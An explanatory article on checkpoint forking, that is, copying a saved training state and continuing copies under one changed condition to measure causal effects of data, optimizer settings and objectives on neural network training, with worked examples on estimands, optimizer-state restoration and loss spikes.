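# Checkpoint forking as a controlled experiment on training dynamics

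## What a checkpoint fork is and what it holds fixed

A checkpoint fork is an experiment in which a researcher saves a neural network's training run partway through, copies the saved files, and continues training the copies under conditions that differ in one respect. If the resulting models differ by more than chance would explain, the researcher attributes the difference to the condition that varied. Researchers use forks to find out how a set of documents, an optimizer setting or a training objective affects a model, which usually costs much less than training a new model for each question.

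### Training as a repeated update

A neural network computes its outputs using a large collection of numbers called weights, which training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the training program draws a batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs were. It then computes the gradient, the direction of movement in the weights that would change the loss fastest. The optimizer, which is part of the training program, uses the gradient to update the weights.

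Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write a whole run as one expression:

θ_T = 𝒯(θ_0; ξ_1, …, ξ_T)

Here θ_0 is the initial weights, θ_T is the weights after T steps, and 𝒯 is the update rule, applied T times. Each ξ_t is all the randomness in step t: the order of the examples, any augmentation (random alterations such as cropping an image), the units that dropout switches off, and small variations in the hardware's arithmetic. Fixing every ξ_t makes the final weights depend only on θ_0.

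A fork needs more than the weights to start from. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in their survey *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, say that a training procedure has memory if its next update depends on earlier history even when the current weights and batch are known. Nearly all modern training has memory in this sense, because the program carries other quantities from step to step. Together with the weights, these quantities make up the training state. The next update depends only on this state and fresh randomness, so a checkpoint must contain the whole training state if a copy is to continue as the original would have.

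| Part of the training state | What it is |
|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers with which the network computes |
| Optimizer state | Running averages of past gradients; Adam, a common optimizer, keeps one average of the gradients and one of their squares for every weight |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | The run's place in the plan that sets how large each update is |
| Data position | Which examples the run has used, and which come next |
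| Random-number-generator states | The points from which the program will make its next random draws |

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also count state that only some training recipes have: the running means and variances of batch normalization, the slow-moving average of the weights that some methods use as a teacher, and the queues of stored examples in contrastive learning. The parts of the training state differ widely in how long their influence lasts. An optimizer average with a decay factor of 0.9 loses half of a gradient's influence in six or seven steps; at 0.99 that takes about 69 steps, and at 0.999 several hundred. An error in the data position can alter every batch that follows, so its influence has no such half-life.

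### A small example

Suppose a small language model has trained for 10,000 steps, and the experimenter suspects it is learning which river runs through a certain town from documents that mention both. The experimenter saves the full training state at step 10,000 and starts two continuations from it. One trains on the batches the original run would have used next. The other trains on the same batches in the same order, except that the experimenter has replaced the sentence about the river in 300 documents with an unrelated sentence of equal length. At step 12,000, the experimenter asks both models the same questions about the town. Say the model trained on the original documents gives the right river a probability of 0.42, and the model trained on the edited documents gives it 0.31.

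The two continuations make up the fork, and each is called an arm. The treated arm trains on the edited documents, and the control arm trains on the originals. Step 10,000 is the branch point, and the horizon is the number of steps from there to the measurement, here 2,000. Continuation noise is all the randomness after the branch point.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) use a similar method in *Rewriting History* to study the origins of factual knowledge and gender bias in language models. They select test items on which a model shows the behavior of interest, then find and edit the documents in one stretch of its training data that match those items. They return to the checkpoint before that stretch, with its optimizer state, and retrain on the edited data. Their control is the original run's checkpoint at the same step. This avoids training a second continuation as the control, but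 it works only to the extent that retraining on the unedited documents would reproduce the original checkpoint.

The method comes from experiments on image classifiers. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and continued training each with a different data order and different augmentations. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, called this procedure parent-child spawning. The randomness was the treatment in those experiments. Kwok and colleagues instead gave both copies identical randomness and slightly perturbed the weights of one. The terminology still varies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define a "forked-run experiment", while other authors write of branched training or spawn-and-perturb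 experiments, so a reader searching the literature will need all of these names.

### Outcomes and counterfactuals

Let Y(a, c, s) be the outcome at the horizon when a continuation starts from checkpoint c, receives treatment a, and draws its continuation noise from seed s. In the example, Y(1, c, s) is 0.31 and Y(0, c, s) is 0.42. Their difference,

D(c, s) = Y(1, c, s) − Y(0, c, s),

is the paired difference, here −0.11.

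Each of the two outcomes is the other's counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same run under the other treatment. The experimenter can observe both because a training state is a set of files that can be copied. In most sciences, only one can be observed. A patient either takes the drug or does not, so a medical trial has to compare groups of different people. Statisticians who work with simulations also use the same random draws for both treatments, a technique called common random numbers.

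The notation includes both the checkpoint c and the seed s because the effect can change with either. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis define the effect of a treatment as the average of the paired differences over seeds, so a single fork gives only one sample of that difference. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) ran three pairs from each of many checkpoints of a small transformer, tripling the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) for 200 steps in the treated arm. The change in test loss 500 steps after the branch point varied much more between checkpoints than between repeated pairs from the same checkpoint. Even an accurate measurement of the effect at step 10,000 might therefore be a poor guide to the effect at step 50,000.

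The horizon matters too, although Y leaves it implicit, because an effect that is detectable soon after two runs diverge may not be detectable at the end of training. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) wanted to measure what one training example does to a finished model. They argue that this takes two runs that match in every bit until they diverge, differ in one row of one batch, and are deterministic afterwards. They trained every arm from scratch instead of copying a checkpoint, and confirmed that arms with the same seed had identical weights at step 199. At step 200 they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch with text containing a short passage. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a given passage predicted it better than models that had not, by about 0.04 nats (a unit of log-probability), at all eight seeds. At the final step, 9,536, Speck and Shepard no longer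 detected a difference.

### What the shared past removes

Both arms share everything that happened before the branch point, so none of it can explain a difference between them. This includes unrecorded events, such as a corrupted batch at step 3,000 or an unlucky initialization. Statistical adjustment, by contrast, can account only for measured variables.

If an experimenter instead trains two models separately, one with the river documents and one without, and they start from different weights and see their data in different orders, the gap between them mixes the effect of the documents with the effects of starting weights and data order. With enough compute, the experimenter could train many models of each kind and average out those other effects. Someone comparing two published models can't do this, and such models typically also differ in their corpora and training settings.

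Successive checkpoints of a single run share an initialization and much of their history, but many things change together as the run proceeds, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tests a score meant to capture how strongly a checkpoint responds to small disturbances. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with how far apart disturbed and undisturbed training ended up, while the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.984. The checkpoints that responded strongly may have been the ones taking large steps at the time. Controlling for learning rate and update size is of limited help with ten related observations, since it left the analysis with six degrees of freedom.

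More careful observational work narrows the problem. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) correlates pairs of measurements across the checkpoints of each run, and counts runs, not checkpoints, as independent observations. It also subtracts a time trend from both measurements and correlates what is left, trying trends of several shapes. This controls for smooth drift, but not for a third quantity that rises and falls with both measurements. A fork can control for such a quantity if its influence came before the branch point.

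Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, used a fork to separate the effect of giving a model new data from that of giving it more data, which are otherwise hard to tell apart. Ma took small transformers that had trained on 64 binary strings and copied the weights of each into several branches. One branch received new strings, and another received the same number of repeats of strings it already had. Both then trained for 800 updates, using the same random numbers to choose minibatches. A difference between these branches therefore cannot come from the nominal size of the dataset or the amount of training.

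The arms start from the same checkpoint but diverge once the treated arm makes its first different update. After that, their gradients will differ even on identical batches. The treatment causes these later differences, so they are part of its effect, and adjusting for them would remove some of what the fork is meant to measure.

### What researchers fork for

The most direct use of forks is to study the effects of data, as in the experiments of Nadkarni and colleagues, Speck and Shepard, and Ma. Researchers also use them to study optimizer settings. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how large a batch a language model can train on before its loss suffers. From checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, they started branches with different batch sizes, trained each for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch whose loss stayed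 within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes. This limit was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents. Because they also scaled the learning rate by the square root of the change in batch size, their result does not isolate the effect of batch size.

The same issue is sharper when the arms differ in training objective. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning from the same pretraining checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. The reinforcement learning arm was rewarded for correct final answers to math problems, while the supervised arm was trained to imitate worked solutions. After 10 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning gave better single-attempt accuracy on grade-school problems than fine-tuning on one solution per problem. Fine-tuning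 on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, did better than reinforcement learning at solving a problem within 8 or 32 attempts. The shared checkpoint rules out differences in pretraining as an explanation for either result. But the arms differ in the information they receive as well as in the objective, and the comparison depends on how many solutions the supervised arm gets.

### What can differ by accident

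All of this assumes that the arms differ only where the experimenter intended, and there are three common ways for that to fail.

Both arms of a fork need to start with the same optimizer state. If the control arm resumes with its saved running averages and the treated arm starts with empty ones, the difference between them reflects the reset as well as the treatment. Resetting both arms, as Ma did, makes them comparable, but the result then describes training after a reset. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) instead resumes its branches with the saved averages, with no reset and no additional warmup.

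Data order is easy to disturb without noticing. If the experimenter deletes 300 documents instead of replacing them, every later document may move forward into a different batch, and the arms will differ in data order for the rest of the experiment. Speck and Shepard avoided this by overwriting one row and leaving the other 255 in place.

Nondeterminism is the hardest difference between runs to see. Two runs with the same code, seed and data can still produce slightly different numbers, for instance because a processor adds the same terms in a different order and rounds differently. These small differences can grow. Kwok and colleagues found that disturbing a single weight early in training was enough to make otherwise identical runs diverge. Truong therefore ran the control arm twice from each of three checkpoints before measuring anything, and required the two runs to agree in every bit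 of the weights, the optimizer state and the raw outputs. Matching accuracy would not have been enough, because two runs that have diverged can round to the same score.

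## Stating the causal claim before branching

If a control arm repeats bit for bit, nondeterminism can't explain a difference between arms, but that doesn't settle what the difference shows. In the river example, editing 300 documents lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.42 to 0.31. Someone might cite that result as evidence that the edit mattered in this run, that edits like it usually matter, or even that the original model learned about the river from those documents. These claims need different experiments, so it is better to choose between them before branching.

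The estimand is the exact quantity an experimenter wants to estimate. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues for fixing it before choosing a method, and uses influence functions to show what can go wrong otherwise. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model. In practice, they can track a quantity that is meaningful but different from the one actual retraining would give.

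### Four claims and their estimands

In the table, E_s means the average over continuation noise with the checkpoint held fixed, and E_c,s means the average over checkpoints and continuation noise.

| Claim | Estimand | In the river example |
|---|---|---|
| Pair effect | D(c, s) = Y(1, c, s) − Y(0, c, s) | From step 10,000, with these batches and random draws, the edit lowered the probability by 0.11 |
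| Checkpoint average | E_s[D(c, s)] | From step 10,000, the edit lowers the probability on average over data orders and other noise |
| Population average | E_c,s[D(c, s)] | Across a stated set of checkpoints, such edits lower the probability on average |
| Origin claim | Y(1, c₀, s₀) − Y(0, c₀, s₀), where c₀ and s₀ belong to the original run | The original model knows the river because of these documents |

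*MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the pair effect from the averages in data attribution, the study of how training examples shape a model. Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave, on average over training randomness, if the data changed. *MAGIC* instead addresses what an example did to one particular model. Averaging that effect over many seeds gives the quantity most methods predict, but the average does not determine what happened in any one model. *f-INE* (2025) warns that someone who confuses the two may delete data because it had little influence in one run, only to see performance drop in the next.

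The experimenter must decide which checkpoints the population average covers. Checkpoints from different steps of one run support a claim about that run, but a claim about a training recipe needs runs with different initializations. The noise should also be independent between checkpoints. Truong computed each continuation's seed from its checkpoint's identity and the repeat number. If every checkpoint had used the same seeds, they would all have trained on the same batch sequences, and an unusual sequence would have shifted all the results together.

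An edit's average effect across checkpoints may differ from its effect at every one of them. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which degrading the training data early caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. If an edit lowers a probability by 0.20 at early checkpoints and has no effect at an equal number of late ones, the average effect is −0.10, which matches neither group.

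The origin claim is about the original run's history. c₀ is the last checkpoint before that run encountered the factor, s₀ is the noise the run had, and the horizon extends to the model whose behavior is being explained. In the river example, the model had already trained for 10,000 steps and had probably seen other documents about the town. The fork changed only the next 2,000 steps. To learn where the model's knowledge came from, the experimenter would have to branch before the first relevant document, which could take nearly as much compute as training from scratch. The hardware's contribution to s₀ is usually lost, so in practice the experimenter estimates an average over noise from c₀ and treats it as evidence about the original run.

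Nadkarni and colleagues made this easier by choosing facts whose learning they could date. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly, provided it kept doing so until a set later checkpoint. They then edited the data the model saw just before it learned the fact.

### What a single pair can settle

If a fork is bitwise deterministic, one pair of runs is enough to determine the pair effect. Rerunning either arm would give the same weights and the same answers to the same questions, so the effect of −0.11 has no sampling error and doesn't need a significance test.

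The result is still weak, because training can be so sensitive that a trivial edit would have had the same effect. Suppose the experimenter had instead moved a comma in 300 documents about cooking, and the probability had fallen to 0.33. The river sentences would then explain little of the original drop. The pair shows only that making the change had an effect. To test whether the content of the change mattered, the experimenter needs a sham arm, which receives a change of similar size that lacks the supposed cause.

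The same ambiguity arises when researchers edit a model's input. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, examined a small language model during a loss spike, a sudden jump in the loss. Its worst prediction was the ending of the word "Commandery", where the loss was 610 nats. Replacing the preceding fragment, "Command", with a comma cut the loss to 12.7 nats. Other replacements for "Command", including a single space, had similar effects, as did swaps elsewhere in the context. The model's instability is therefore a better explanation for the high loss than a problem with that word.

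When reruns from the same checkpoint on the same data differ, comparing one treated run with one control run doesn't isolate the effect of the treatment. Nadkarni and colleagues found such differences, which they attributed to splitting the work across GPUs. In one test on a 1-billion-parameter model, they replaced documents that a retrieval method had matched to questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. Mean accuracy on the targeted questions was 89.8% after retraining on the original data and 86.0% after retraining on the edited data, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 2.8 points across three runs each. The difference between one run of each kind would have a standard deviation of about √(0.8² + 2.8²) = 2.9 points. If the differences are roughly normal, about one pair in ten would show higher accuracy after retraining on the edited data.

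### Adding a factor and removing it

Removing a factor tests whether it is necessary for the behavior, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Both results depend on what else is in the data and what the checkpoint has already learned.

Nadkarni and colleagues ran both tests on facts such as the capital of France. They hypothesized that a model learns such a fact from documents that mention both the country and the city. For the removal test, they replaced all such documents in one stretch of training, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents, depending on the model and the stretch. Accuracy fell on the facts that the model had originally learned in that stretch, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above a baseline that always guesses the most common answer, so the model still learned many of the facts without those documents. Replacing every document that mentioned either the country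 or the city stopped the learning completely. But that meant replacing 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents, so the result gives little information about what in them mattered.

For the addition test, they moved documents that mentioned both names from the next stretch of training into the current one. The model then did better on facts that it had originally learned only later. From that checkpoint, the added documents could make it learn some of these facts earlier, but not all of them.

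Nadkarni and colleagues define a causal effect as a measurable change in behavior after a controlled change to the data. By that definition, a factor can be one cause among several, and removing it need not eliminate the behavior. This standard is reasonable for the pair effect and the averages, but someone making the origin claim should also report how much of the behavior remains after the factor is removed.

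A factor can accompany a behavior in every run and still not be sufficient for it. Truong, Truong and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it generalizes to new ones, in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026). They measured how evenly the network's internal representations spread across the available directions. In all ten transformer runs, this measure fell below about 0.61 before the network generalized. In a simpler network it fell to 0.15, yet accuracy on new examples stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, so the fall is not sufficient for generalization.

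They consider the fall necessary, but their evidence for that is weaker. When they blended the representations of different examples to keep the measure high, generalization came 5,020 steps later on average, but all ten runs still generalized. Either the blending did not keep the measure high enough, or a network can generalize without the fall. The blending may also have delayed generalization through the gradients or the optimizer's running averages, so they call their evidence "interventional" and avoid the word "causal".

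### When two sources each suffice

Removal can give a misleading answer when a behavior has more causes than it needs. Suppose the training data includes an encyclopedia and a set of travel guides, and either is enough to teach the model which river runs through the town. The experimenter runs four arms from one checkpoint and measures the probability of the right answer:

| | Travel guides kept | Travel guides removed |
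|---|---|---|
| **Encyclopedia kept** | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| **Encyclopedia removed** | 0.41 | 0.12 |

Removing either source alone lowers the probability by 0.01, so an experimenter who tried only those two removals might conclude that neither source mattered. Removing both lowers it by 0.30. With neither present, adding either one raises it from 0.12 to 0.41. Each source is sufficient but not necessary, which philosophers call overdetermination.

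The interaction measures how far the effect of one source depends on the other:

0.42 − 0.41 − 0.41 + 0.12 = −0.28

The interaction between two sources would be zero if their effects added up. Testing every combination of k sources takes 2^k arms, which soon becomes too many to run. A smaller experiment removes all the suspected sources together and, if the behavior disappears, restores them one at a time.

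The model may also have seen the second source before the branch point, in which case both arms inherit its effects. If the model learned about the river from the encyclopedia by step 9,000, removing the travel guides after step 10,000 will show no effect. Nadkarni and colleagues offer earlier documents as one explanation for the learning that survived their removals. A null result from a removal therefore means only that the factor was unnecessary after that checkpoint, given the rest of the model's data.

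### Immediate and accumulated effects

Both arms have the same weights at the branch point, so any difference in loss or gradient between the treatments there is the immediate effect. After the first update the weights differ, and later measurements also reflect how training amplified or shrank the earlier differences. These measurements give the accumulated effect, which depends on how many training steps after the branch they are taken.

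Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Loss, Different Gradients*, measured both in an image classifier. Their two arms computed the loss identically but used different rules for its gradient. At the same state and on the same images, the losses were bit-for-bit identical, while the gradients differed by about one part in a thousand at each of the 43 points they checked. Over 1,000 updates on identical images, the weights moved substantially apart, both from a random initialization and from a checkpoint 1,000 updates into training. Anyone who compared only the losses at the branch point would have concluded that the treatment did nothing.

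However, models with different weights can still behave similarly. When Peng and colleagues trained complete classifiers with each rule, the mean accuracies differed by less than one percentage point in all seven settings, and neither rule was consistently better. An accumulated effect can also fade, as it did for the passages that Speck and Shepard inserted.

The immediate effect is the right estimand for a claim about how a treatment changes an update, while the accumulated effect is the right one for a claim about the resulting model. Summing immediate effects measured along the control arm's path does not give the accumulated effect, because the treated arm passes through different states.

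### The PaLM loss spikes

In 2022, Google researchers described repeated loss spikes, roughly 20 according to *COPUS* (2026), during the training of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) recounts how the PaLM team dealt with them. The team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, including those the model had seen just before and during it. The spike did not recur. The team later trained the model on the skipped batches from a different state, and the loss did not spike then either.

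| | Batches from around the spike | Other batches |
|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike** | Spike | No spike |
| **Different checkpoint** | No spike | No spike |

The bottom right cell is ordinary training. Skipping the batches prevented the spike, which suggests that the batches caused it (top row). The same batches caused no spike from another checkpoint, which suggests that the checkpoint caused it (left column). Counting a spike as 1 and no spike as 0, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, which is the whole effect. The spike needed both the batches and the state, whereas in the river example either source was enough. The pair effect of the batches is 1 at the first checkpoint and 0 at the other, so the population average of this effect could be close to zero even though this spike needed the batches.

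This reasoning assumes that the same batches would have caused a second spike from the first checkpoint. Otherwise, restarting alone might have been enough to avoid it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a model with 375 billion parameters, describes such replays. Around step 199,555 the loss jumped from roughly 0.9 to 18, and training restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within the next four steps. A replay from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike. If all the replays used the same batches, noise accumulated over the extra 3,500 steps must have changed the weights in the longer one. Since the sixth attempt didn't spike in that window either, the top left cell is better thought of as a probability than a certainty.

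The *K2-Horizon* run then spiked again near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. It resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to an earlier checkpoint got it past the last spike. An experimenter would have called the first rollback a success after checking for spikes over 100 steps, but not after checking over 1,000.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models trained at deliberately high learning rates. Skipping batches with extreme losses and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. They concluded that the cause lay in the weights and optimizer state rather than in individual batches. A change to the network gives stronger evidence that the spikes depend on more than the data. Adding learnable scaling factors to the normalization layers, which keep the size of internal signals steady, prevented these spikes in all five matched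 pairs of runs. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) shows that changing only the initialization seed can also move a spike to a different step.

The data can still matter on average. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that batches where spikes occurred contained many long, repeated sequences of tokens. A sequence that coincided with a spike in one data order might not do so after reshuffling, but a run that ignored such sequences had fewer spikes in gradient size than one that did not, though it still had some. Some developers build the interaction between the data and the model's state into their training procedure. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes skipping the update when a spike occurs and returning that batch's data to later batches at random, which makes sense only if the data is usually harmless when the model is in another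 state.

### Writing the claim down

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend specifying the branch point, the horizon and the period during which the arms share their data order before the experiment begins. Otherwise the experimenter can look at the results and pick the horizon with the largest difference. A claim can follow this form:

*From [branch point], [treatment] rather than [control] changes [outcome] by [amount] after [horizon], on average over [population].*

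The claim should state how long the treatment lasts, which may be shorter than the horizon. Truong's increase in weight decay, for example, ended 300 steps before the measurement. The outcome should be one that the treatment could plausibly change and that would not occur without it. "The loss recovered after we skipped the batches" would be a poor choice for a spike experiment, because the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps without skipping in a 546-billion-parameter run that Molybog and colleagues studied.

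For the river example, the completed template might be:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Replace the river sentence in 300 listed documents with an unrelated sentence of equal length, throughout the 2,000 steps |
| Control | Keep the original sentences, with the same batches in the same order as the treated arm |
| Branch point | Step 10,000, with the full training state restored in both arms |
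| Horizon | 2,000 steps |
| Outcome | Mean probability of the correct river over a fixed list of questions |
| Population | Continuations of this checkpoint, over all data orders and dropout draws that the training program could produce |

These entries describe a checkpoint average. If the population were this checkpoint with one named seed, the claim would describe a pair effect, and one deterministic pair could settle it. If the population were checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 50,000 of many separately initialized runs, the claim would describe a population average. The origin claim would also require moving the branch point back to before the first document about the river and extending the horizon to the finished model.

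## Restoring optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule

In the river example, both arms start at step 10,000 with the full training state restored. The weights are easy to restore correctly, since every checkpoint contains them and a model with the wrong weights gives visibly wrong outputs. Errors in the optimizer state or the learning-rate schedule are harder to notice because they affect only the updates after the branch point, not the model's outputs at it.

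### Adam's update after a restart

For each weight θ, Adam keeps one running average of the gradient g and one of its square:

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

These are called the first and second moments. Both start at zero, so early in training they are too small. Adam corrects this bias by dividing each average by a factor that starts small and approaches 1 as the step count t grows:

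m̂_t = m_t / (1 − β₁^t),  v̂_t = v_t / (1 − β₂^t)

It then updates the weight:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. AdamW, a variant common in language-model training, also shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ of its value at every step, where λ is the weight decay.

Suppose that β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, and that the saved averages for one weight at step 10,000 are m = 0.1 and v = 1. This happens when gradients of size about 1 mostly cancel out. If the next gradient is 0.1, the size of the next update depends on what the program restores:

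| Restored | m̂ | √v̂ | Size of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and step counter | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1η |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | η |
| Step counter only | 0.01 | 0.0032 | 3.2η |
| Averages only | 1 | 32 | 0.03η |

If neither Adam's moving averages nor its step counter is restored, bias correction gives m̂ = g and √v̂ = |g|, so the first update to every weight has size η, the full learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. If the experimenter zeroes the averages but keeps the old counter, Adam makes almost no correction, and the first update is about 3.2η (0.1/√0.001 times the learning rate). Later updates can be larger, and with a constant gradient they would peak at about 6.6η on the twelfth step.

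At these settings, the half-life of a gradient's influence (ln 0.5/ln β) is about 7 steps in m and 693 in v. However, an error in either average can still affect training after the error has decayed, because it has already changed the weights.

Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, copied only the first moment from one training run into a matched run. This didn't immediately change the recipient's weights or outputs, but further training on the same data produced growing differences in its weights and internal activations. *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) found that resetting only the second moment improved a game-playing agent's learning considerably, while resetting only the first did not. An experimenter therefore can't assume that either moment is safe to lose.

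### Restarts and the choice of control

Suppose the experimenter has lost the optimizer's averages, restarts the treated arm without them, and uses the original run as the control. The original run gives the right river a probability of 0.42, and the treated arm gives it 0.31. The experimenter then restarts a second arm the same way but trains it on the unedited documents, and it gives 0.36. Restarting alone lowered the probability by 0.06, and editing the documents lowered it by only 0.05 in a restarted run.

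The bias can go in either direction. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?*, Mitra (2026) repeatedly interrupted the fine-tuning of a GPT-2-style language model. When the program restored everything, the model's final perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) was 24.86, the same as in uninterrupted training. When the program discarded both of the optimizer's averages at each interruption and warmed the learning rate up again, perplexity rose to 25.61 with short, frequent interruptions and 25.21 with long ones.

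Resets can also help when the optimizer's averages are stored in low-precision number formats, as Topollai and Choromanska (2026) found in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training*. They calculate that in BF16, a common 16-bit format, about 95% of updates to v round back to the value already stored when β₂ = 0.999. The average then responds too slowly to changes in the gradients, and resetting it restores its responsiveness. Resets were often much less useful at full precision. If only the treated arm were reset in a low-precision run, the resulting improvement could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment.

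Restarting both arms without the averages removes this bias, but the effect may then be quite different from the effect in a run that keeps them. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) trained pairs of small networks from a shared ancestor on different histories, until both reconstructed two signals about equally well. They then gave both networks the same ten updates, which favored the signal that each had previously neglected. On a scale of relative accuracy from −1 to 1, one network shifted 0.195 further than the other when both kept their Adam state, but the difference was 0.010 when both started with fresh state.

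Swapping the networks' second moments reversed the original difference, while swapping their first moments changed it little. By update 500, the difference was close to zero whether the optimizer state was kept or reset. Someone who reset the optimizer state in both arms and measured after ten updates would have concluded that the two histories left the networks almost equally adaptable, which was untrue of the networks with the state they had built up in training.

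The control should be a rerun from the same restored checkpoint, using the same code as the treated arm, because even when the checkpoint seems complete, the restored run may differ from the original in its software, hardware or data position. Nadkarni and colleagues reran the control this way in their experiments on factual knowledge, repeating each run three or five times. The original run is still useful for checking the restoration. If the rerun control doesn't match it, something besides the treatment has changed.

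Copying the state can also introduce errors. If two arms share the same arrays in memory, training one changes the starting point of the other. To prevent this, Truong checked that no part of an arm's weights or optimizer state shared storage with the checkpoint.

### The learning-rate schedule

Adam's bias correction and the learning-rate schedule both depend on a step count, and a program may keep a separate counter for each. Restoring one counter doesn't guarantee that the other is right. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes training speech-recognition models, warns that two consecutive jobs of 20,000 steps are generally not equivalent to one job of 40,000, because a restart can rebuild the optimizer, schedule and data position differently.

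The most obvious schedule error is to repeat the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero to its peak. Suppose a schedule warms up over 1,000 steps and then stays constant. If only the treated arm repeats the warm-up after the branch point, its learning rates over the next 2,000 steps will add up to 25% less than the control's, and it may learn less about the river for that reason alone.

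Mitra encountered a subtler schedule error. An earlier draft of the paper reported that a special method for resuming training recovered 60% to 82% of the accuracy lost to interruptions. Mitra could not reproduce this, and traced the method's apparent advantage almost entirely to the control's schedule, which ran on clock time and so kept lowering the learning rate while the computer was idle. When the control's schedule advanced only during training, the method's advantage on an image-classification task was 0.05 percentage points, well within the noise.

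A new warm-up is sometimes reasonable, especially if the optimizer's averages are missing and the first updates would otherwise be too large. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend applying the same warm-up to both arms in that case. To separate the effects of resetting and warming up, they propose three branches: one that keeps the optimizer state, one that resets it, and one that resets it and warms up the learning rate.

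Because loss usually falls as the learning rate decays, researchers often end each short branch with a decay to zero before measuring it. Both arms then need the same decay, and the horizon must include it. The decay may change which arm is better. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) tests for such changes by decaying the learning rate to zero over 5,000 steps in 100-million-parameter models trained with different warm-up lengths, then comparing their rankings before and after. The experimenter should decide in advance whether the claim is about the ranking before the decay or after it.

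Learning-rate decay also changes the checkpoint itself. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that checkpoints saved after the decay were sharper, meaning small changes to their weights raised the loss more, and that fine-tuning them at a fixed learning rate caused more forgetting. For one model, SmolLM, forgetting increased suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. If the claim is about the middle of training, a checkpoint from before the decay is a better branch point than a finished model with its learning rate raised again.

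Finally, the schedule can differ because the arms have different lengths. Suppose the experimenter adds documents to the treated arm, so that it trains for 2,200 steps while the control trains for 2,000. If each arm follows a cosine schedule (a smooth decay shaped like half a cosine wave) that reaches zero at its own last step, the learning rates differ at almost every step. At step 1,000, the learning rate is 50% of its peak in the control and 57% in the treated arm. Replacing documents instead of adding them avoids this difference. If the experiment is meant to test the effect of adding data, both arms can train at a constant rate for their different lengths and then decay over the same number of steps, although the treated arm will still have made more updates.

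### Checkpoints without optimizer state

Developers often publish only a model's weights, partly because the rest of the state is so large. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a complete checkpoint is at least seven times as large as the model in a 16-bit format. It contains the 16-bit weights, plus a copy of the weights, m and v in 32-bit format, each twice as large as the 16-bit weights. Researchers studying continued pretraining often reset the optimizer to imitate starting from a public model, as in *Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025).

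The best solution is to use a run whose optimizer state is available. Nadkarni and colleagues chose the OLMo 2 models for this reason, and retrained the 1-billion-parameter version for its first 10,000 steps to get a complete checkpoint every 500 steps. Retraining takes too much compute unless the model is small or the branch point is early.

If the optimizer state for a public checkpoint is unavailable, the experimenter can continue training it as a single run on ordinary data until Adam's moving averages build up, then save a new, complete checkpoint and branch from that. At β₂ = 0.999, the average of squared gradients, v, needs about 3,000 steps to reach 95% of its normal weighting. Because the optimizer reset happens before the arms split, it can't explain a difference between them. The experimenter can make claims only about this continued run, since the restart may have moved the weights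 somewhere the original run would not have gone.

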